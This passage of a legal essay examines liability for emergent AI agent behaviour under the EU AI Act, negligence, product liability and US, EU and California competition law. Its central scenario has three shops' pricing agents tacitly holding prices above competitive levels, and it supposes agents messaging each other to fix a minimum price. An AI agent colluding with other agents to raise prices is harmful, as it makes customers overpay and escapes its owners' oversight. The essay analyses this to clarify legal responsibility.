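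The Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. Providers must also report serious incidents, and a substantial change to a system requires a new assessment unless the provider planned for the change in the original one. These duties suit emergent behaviour well because they continue after release, and tests before release may not find everything. However, a provider may be unable to observe another company's agent, which limits how well it can monitor interactions between the two systems.

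Most of these duties are not yet in force. The Act set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. According to Stanciuc, the package that followed delayed a core part of the Act. Duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over intrusions by their agents.

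### Why competition law usually requires an agreement

Competition law deals directly with harm to a whole market, but its main rules against price-fixing depend on what the sellers did together. The US Sherman Act and California's Cartwright Act prohibit agreements that restrain trade, as Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains. EU law also prohibits "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination, but it still allows sellers to adapt to what they see their competitors do.

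Donald Turner made the classic defence of this requirement in a 1962 article. He argued that a seller with few competitors has to consider how they will react, and that this is ordinary business behaviour. A court could hardly order the seller to set prices as if its competitors did not exist. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers who keep prices high in this way do so by choice, and that courts could treat that choice as a kind of agreement. US courts have mostly sided with Turner.

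Pricing programs weaken Turner's practical point. A tester can give a program invented prices and record its responses, whereas nobody can test how a human manager would have reacted to a different price. Calvano and colleagues tested their programs in a similar way. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit programs that use certain collusive strategies, such as punishing a competitor's price cut. But a seller who responds to a price cut with one of its own may be engaging in the competition the law is meant to protect. To distinguish punishment from competition, the tester would have to look at what happens over many rounds, and a language model might not respond the same way twice.

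Companies can also become responsible for coordination they did not start. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian travel booking system told travel agencies that it was capping their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless they distanced themselves from it, for instance by objecting. A company that finds a price-fixing proposal in its AI agent's messages should therefore probably not ignore it.

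### New state laws on pricing algorithms

California amended the Cartwright Act in October 2025 through AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment concerns "common" pricing algorithms, which have at least two users and use competitors' data. *California Business and Professions Code § 16729* (2025) makes it unlawful to use or distribute one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Such conspiracies were already illegal, so this provision mainly clarifies that the law covers software.

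The California law now also prohibits coercing someone into adopting a price that a common algorithm recommends. Alston & Bird (2025) note that this ban applies even without an agreement, and that the law makes no exception for shared tools that use only public data. The law makes it easier to start a lawsuit as well. In federal court, claimants generally have to set out facts that rule out independent action, according to Morgan Lewis' *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard* (2025). Complaints under the California law no longer have to do this. Claimants still have to prove the agreement later, but they are more likely to reach the stage at which they can demand the defendant's documents.

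California's law does not affect programs that a company develops or uses only for itself, as Paul, Weiss' *California restricts use of common pricing algorithms* explains. It therefore targets competitors that use the same pricing service and leaves out separate programs that learn to keep prices high by monitoring each other's prices. New York's law is narrower in subject, since *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, lists it among measures on residential property, whereas California's covers algorithms generally.

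The law is unsettled when competing shops build their own agents on the same language model. Someone could argue that the model is a common pricing algorithm, because it has many users and each agent gives it competitors' prices. Even if that argument succeeded, claimants would need to show a conspiracy or coercion.

### Three pricing agents under four kinds of law

Suppose three shops sell the same product, which costs each of them 10. Each shop has its own agent, which reads the other shops' prices online and tries to maximise its owner's profit. The agents never exchange messages, but they keep the price at 15, when competition would have brought it down to 11. If 1,000 customers each buy one a week, together they overpay by 4,000 a week.

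| Area of law | Main obstacle to a claim | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | No general duty to charge low prices, and the loss is purely financial | Physical harm to a customer |
| Product liability | The EU Directive does not cover overpayment | Injury, or damage to private property or data |
| EU AI Act | Ordinary retail pricing is not a high-risk use | A listed use, such as pricing health insurance |
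| Competition law | No agreement between the shops | Messages between the agents, or a conspiracy through a shared pricing service |

Foreseeability is not the obstacle in any of these. For years, researchers have published evidence that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high, so the shops could hardly call the result unforeseeable. Customers would lose a negligence claim because of the kind of loss and the lack of a duty. A claim under the Directive would fail even if a court found the agents defective.

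The outcome under competition law would change if the agents emailed each other and agreed on a minimum price. The shops would have trouble arguing that the agreement was not theirs, since they gave the agents the power to set prices and deal with competitors. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice set out when a company is responsible for collusion by an outside contractor, including when it controls the contractor or when it could foresee the collusion and accepted the risk. A court might well apply similar reasoning to a pricing agent.

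If the agents only watch each other, a regulator may still be able to act in some countries. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes if it finds that a feature of the market harms competition, even if no company has broken the law. It might, for example, limit how often prices can change. This suits the pricing agents better than searching for a guilty party, but such investigations are slow and do not compensate people who have already overpaid.

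### Does "emergent" become an excuse?

A company sued over a harmful behaviour has an obvious reason to call it emergent, so Kim's objection to mystifying the word is especially relevant in court. California has blocked the crudest version of this defence. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts describes the rule as narrow but targeted.

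The rule is narrow because the defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. A company can't argue that its agent acted alone, but it could call the behaviour "emergent" to argue that nobody could have expected this kind of harm. That argument should sometimes succeed, because the rule does not make people liable for everything an AI system does. A court can still ask what testing the company did, what was already known about similar systems, and why the agent had the access it used.

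A rule that excused companies for what they did not know would give them a reason not to test. Negligence law partly avoids this by holding companies to the standard of what a reasonable company would have done, and the EU Directive does so by making the manufacturer's actual knowledge irrelevant. Both make it risky for a company to remain ignorant of what others have published.

The opposite mistake would be to hold everyone involved responsible for the whole outcome. Each of the three shops can limit its own agent and check how it affects prices, but cannot control the other two agents. The developer of the underlying model can test how the model responds to a competitor's price cut, but only a regulator can set rules for the whole market. Each may have failed to take a reasonable step, even if no program contains a bug. A manufacturer may also have to pay compensation without having done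 anything wrong, because lawmakers have decided that it can bear the cost of an accident more easily than the victim can.

### Ethical limits that no law enforces

Some lawful behaviour still crosses a limit that the people responsible for an agent want it to respect. One example is high prices that sellers reach without an agreement, at least when the product is essential. Lawmakers may leave such conduct alone because they can't write a workable rule against it, not because they approve of it. People also disagree about ethical limits, and some would see the three shops' prices as ordinary business.

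An owner who wants an agent to respect an ethical limit has to specify it, because an instruction to obey the law will not cover it. The limit may then gain legal force. If a shop advertises that its agent never charges more than 20% above cost, customers may have a claim for misleading advertising if the agent charges more. Common industry practice can have a similar effect. Once most careful companies check their agents for a certain kind of harm, a court may consider a company negligent if it does not.

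Legal and ethical limits can also conflict. With a cost of 10, any of the three shops could cap its price at 12 on its own. If the three agreed on that cap to protect their customers, they could break US competition law, because the Supreme Court held in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982) that agreements between competitors on maximum prices are illegal too.
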